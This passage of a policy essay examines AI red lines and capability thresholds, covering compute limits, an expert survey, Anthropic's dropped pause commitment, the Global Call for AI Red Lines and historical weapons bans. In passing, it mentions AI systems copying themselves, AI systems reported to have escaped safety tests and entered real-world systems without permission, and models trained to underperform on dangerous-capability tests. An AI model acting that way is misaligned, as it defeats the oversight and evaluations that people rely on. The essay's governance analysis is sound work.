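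A computing limit is much easier to check, and it is the only one of the five that a developer can apply before the model exists. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. But a computing limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would be down to the limit in two years, and just as able to attack the grid.

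Koessler and colleagues would combine the three kinds of threshold. Computing power would identify the models that need testing, abilities would trigger safeguards, and a judgement about tolerable risk would help set the ability threshold. In the grid example, the government would first decide what probability of a billion-dollar attack it could tolerate, then estimate how capable a model would have to be to push the probability above that level, and set the pass mark there. Without some argument like this, a pass mark of 20 out of 40 is arbitrary. The estimates would be rough, and Koessler and colleagues want them only to inform the decision.

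### What experts wanted

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), and agreed that Goodhart's law was a problem (1.20).

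Respondents were less supportive of the statement that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative. It scored only 0.62, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. This conflicts somewhat with their wish for outside verification, because a qualitative threshold such as "significantly help" leaves a lot open to dispute when an outsider tries to verify it.

The survey defined a red line more narrowly than campaigners usually do, as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Support for pausing when a system crosses a red line was 1.27, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary capability threshold, even when the developer could not put adequate safeguards in place. Some of that gap follows from the definition, but it also suggests that calling something a red line raises expectations about what happens next.

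Respondents from the private sector slightly opposed using computing thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). They may have known more about how easily developers could get around such thresholds, or they may have expected to be the ones under scrutiny. They made up only about a fifth of the sample, so the difference may be less reliable than it looks. Schuett and colleagues also admit that a questionnaire full of statements about thresholds may have given respondents the impression that thresholds are a good idea.

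The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article to which Stuart Russell contributed, gives three criteria for a good red line on behaviour. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply everywhere. The forbidden act in the grid example does well on all three. The computing limit is clear, but 10²⁶ calculations are not obviously unacceptable. The risk limit forbids something that obviously is, but doesn't define it clearly enough to measure.

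Some of the best-known red lines fail too. The article concedes that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because the effectiveness of advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. For example, a trained chemist may be able to complete a weapon using a sentence that would be useless to a beginner.

Russell and the other contributors also want a red line to be difficult to comply with, so that a simple filter on a model's answers is not enough and developers have to show with high confidence that their systems will not cross it. That would deliberately make the red line a target for safety engineers. Nobody can yet show this for a large language model, so a rule that required it would either start a great deal of safety research or, if governments enforced it immediately, stop many products.

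### Anthropic gives up its automatic pause

The effect of a threshold also depends on what the developer has promised to do on reaching it. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. An earlier version of its policy described what Anthropic would do until "the ASL-3 Required Safeguards are in place", which treats the safeguards as a condition the company has to meet.

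Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and to be more open about its decisions. The new text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from "what we can achieve as an individual company". An anonymous article, Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), quotes the reasoning that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic can still pause, but that now depends on its leaders' judgement.

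*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the employee who led the rewrite, defends it by arguing that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post admits that the company had let people see the commitments as "binding ourselves to the mast", and says that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". A commenter objected that Anthropic's staff had never told them the policy depended on what other companies did, and that if it did, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

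Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the change "basically giving up on hard commitments". He still prefers an open retreat to a promise the company quietly breaks later.

Anthropic's reasoning is much like Altman's in 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first. It is a good argument if rivals would carry on and are less careful. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses.

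The complaint about distortion has some merit, though. When reaching a threshold may force a company to stop, the company has a strong motive to find that its model falls short. In February Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to a commenter on the LessWrong essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, the automated tests were no longer useful, so the company asked 16 of its staff. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. Anthropic then questioned the five again, but not the eleven. There may have been a good reason to check the surprising answers, but checking only those could only move the result toward no. In November, when an automatic pause was no longer at stake, the company announced that it had met its newer threshold for AI research. It seems likely that the lower stakes made this easier to admit, though that is hard to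 prove.

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at its Critical level is weaker than it sounds, because it lasts only until OpenAI itself has *specified* adequate safeguards. Specifying a safeguard is much easier than building one that works.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The best-known attempt to replace such promises with international rules is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

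The organisers' own plan is more modest than that. For the end of 2026, they suggest either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments that starts them. Any treaty would come later and would include a list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance and an independent oversight body. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations.

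The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, which probably helped it to collect so many signatures, but it gives examples. Their verbs differ, which changes what they allow. The example on cyberattacks forbids the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents, so it would presumably allow Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. The one on weapons of mass destruction forbids deploying a system that helps to develop them, but not building such a system. The one on self-replication forbids even developing a system that can copy itself without human authorisation. The Beijing scientists had also required human assistance. The newer wording drops that requirement, so it would permit copying on a researcher's orders, as in the Fudan experiment, but not a system that could copy itself unasked.

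With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on any such list. The closest is a statement the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

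American companies took a different approach a week later, when their executives signed an accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding".

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a summit on AI safety in Barbados that countries should develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", which is later than the campaigners' deadline. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The summit's call to action, as described in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), was mostly about investment in poorer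 countries. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines and common methods of evaluating risks, which governments would need before they could enforce a shared threshold.

So the deadline will almost certainly pass without a binding agreement. The campaign may still have had some influence, since its organisers held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than twenty. But the 21 governments had other reasons to act. Their statement mentions AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and got into real-world systems without permission. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that fast progress might become politically possible only in a crisis. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly,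 2026) is more optimistic about the technical side, arguing that independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and release advanced AI.

### Manheim and von Wendt

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks we have already crossed most of the red lines. In *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, he says that when a dangerous ability arrives, the company releases the model and then people argue about definitions, even though they had expected that everyone would notice and something would change.

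His best example is chemical weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold includes them, but the company says it focuses mainly on biological risks such as pandemics. OpenAI has a category called "Biological and Chemical", but the High threshold it quotes refers only to severe *biological* harm. A reader of either framework could easily think the company monitors chemical risks much more closely than it does.

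Manheim's example of AI agents that act online is weaker. He says people once thought it obvious that such agents should be forbidden, but companies now sell them, and one coding tool lets users turn off both the approval prompts and the sandbox with an option nicknamed "yolo". That fairly describes how attitudes changed, but he doesn't name a government or company that had promised to keep agents offline, so the example looks more like a failed proposal than a crossed red line.

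The same pattern appears in the comments under the essay, where one reader objected that making chemical weapons takes controlled ingredients, expensive equipment and practical skill, none of which a language model can provide. Manheim replied that even small groups could afford the equipment and that experts had told him otherwise. Neither could point to an agreed test for whether the line had been crossed.

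Karl von Wendt, a German novelist whose earlier post on red lines Manheim cites, replied that failure so far is no reason to stop trying. People commit murder, he wrote, but nobody concludes from this that criminal law is unnecessary. He also warned that calling the task impossible is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Manheim supports red lines "if, and only if, they have force behind them". He thinks every line that people draw and then ignore weakens the next one. He fears that if an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would dismiss it as one more crossed line. Von Wendt accepts that too many ignored lines could make people numb, but thinks giving up would solve nothing.

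Manheim seems right about enforcement, and the comparison with criminal law helps his case, because criminal law comes with police and courts. But von Wendt has the better idea of what a red line should cover. He wants rules for decisions that developers make, such as how much computing power they use and which safety tests they run, and he does not count a disaster as a red line. People can argue for a long time about a rule based on an ability that appears gradually, over several models from several companies, because such an ability, unlike a decision, has no date and no responsible person.

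### Prohibitions that held

Supporters of AI red lines often point to other technologies that governments have restricted. Blinding lasers are an encouraging case. In 1995 governments adopted a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although the United States and China had both been developing them. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. There is no good evidence that any army has used such weapons widely since.

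The wording made this ban on blinding lasers easy to accept. It covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and the lasers they use against optical equipment, even though these can blind people by accident. A ban on every laser able to blind would have taken away equipment they relied on. The same wording makes cheating easier, because an army can say that its laser is for use against cameras, and the treaty has no inspectors. The ban has held anyway, which suggests that low demand for these weapons mattered most. Armies have many other ways to put soldiers out of action, and generals don't want their own troops blinded.

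The international wording is very unlikely to be what prevented human reproductive cloning. The Global Call credits the UN's 2005 declaration with establishing a crucial norm, but the declaration is not binding, and 34 countries voted against it, many of them because it also covered research on embryos. National laws and the biological difficulty of cloning probably did more. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, and few people want a copy of themselves or a relative badly enough to risk the miscarriages and deformities that such odds imply. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a baby, but it never produced a DNA test, which could have proved the claim.

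Gene editing was easier and had a more respectable purpose, and the prohibition on it failed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, despite Chinese rules against it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the children were born.

States can break a weapons treaty when demand for the weapon is strong. The Global Call cites the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as proof that rivals can cooperate. It doesn't mention that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret programme in breach of it. The convention has no inspectors, and a laboratory for germ weapons can look like one for vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 does have inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria still used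 chemical weapons after it joined.

On this record, a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission has a fair chance of working, because hardly anyone wants such systems. A ban on AI that speeds up AI research would be more like the ban on germ weapons, because companies and governments want the result and can pursue it in data centres that look like any others. Such a ban would need inspectors from the start, however well it was worded.

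### Public rules and private questions

Inspectors need something to test against, and the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted two things that conflict. If a regulator publishes the exact test, anyone can repeat it and check the result, but developers can also train for it.

When a test measures dangerous abilities, a developer may train its model to score low. If the test consists of forty published attacks on the power grid, the developer could teach the model to refuse those forty, or to do them badly, and leave it quite capable of others. Publishing questions about weapons also carries a risk, because an attacker can learn from good questions which problems matter.

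Keeping the questions private helps only partly. When ARC-AGI's puzzles were hidden, developers could still practise on similar ones. An evaluator may have to invent new kinds of task from time to time, as well as new questions of the existing kinds.

Secrecy also hides the evaluator's mistakes. OpenAI found the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 harness because its staff could examine attempts at the games. If everything had been secret, people might have kept believing the model was much worse at the games than it was. The same error in a test of a dangerous ability would make a model look safe.

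It would probably be most sensible to publish the rule and keep most of the questions secret. A regulator could publish the threshold, the kinds of task, the scoring, the number of runs, the tools the model may use and what the developer must do if it fails. It could add a few sample questions so that outsiders can look for faults. An independent evaluator would keep the rest. Before each test, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and the pass mark, as Anthropic did for software flaws it could not yet describe. Once the evaluator retired the questions and released them, anyone could confirm that it had not changed them to suit the result.

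The public would still have to trust the evaluator in the meantime, so it matters who that is. The experts in the survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to governments (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Accreditation won't be enough if a company can choose its evaluator, pay it and decide what it may see, which is why the 21 governments asked for outside experts with "sufficient access". Some questions about weapons will never be safe to release, even after the evaluator retires them, so a second evaluator with the same clearance would have to check those in the public's place.
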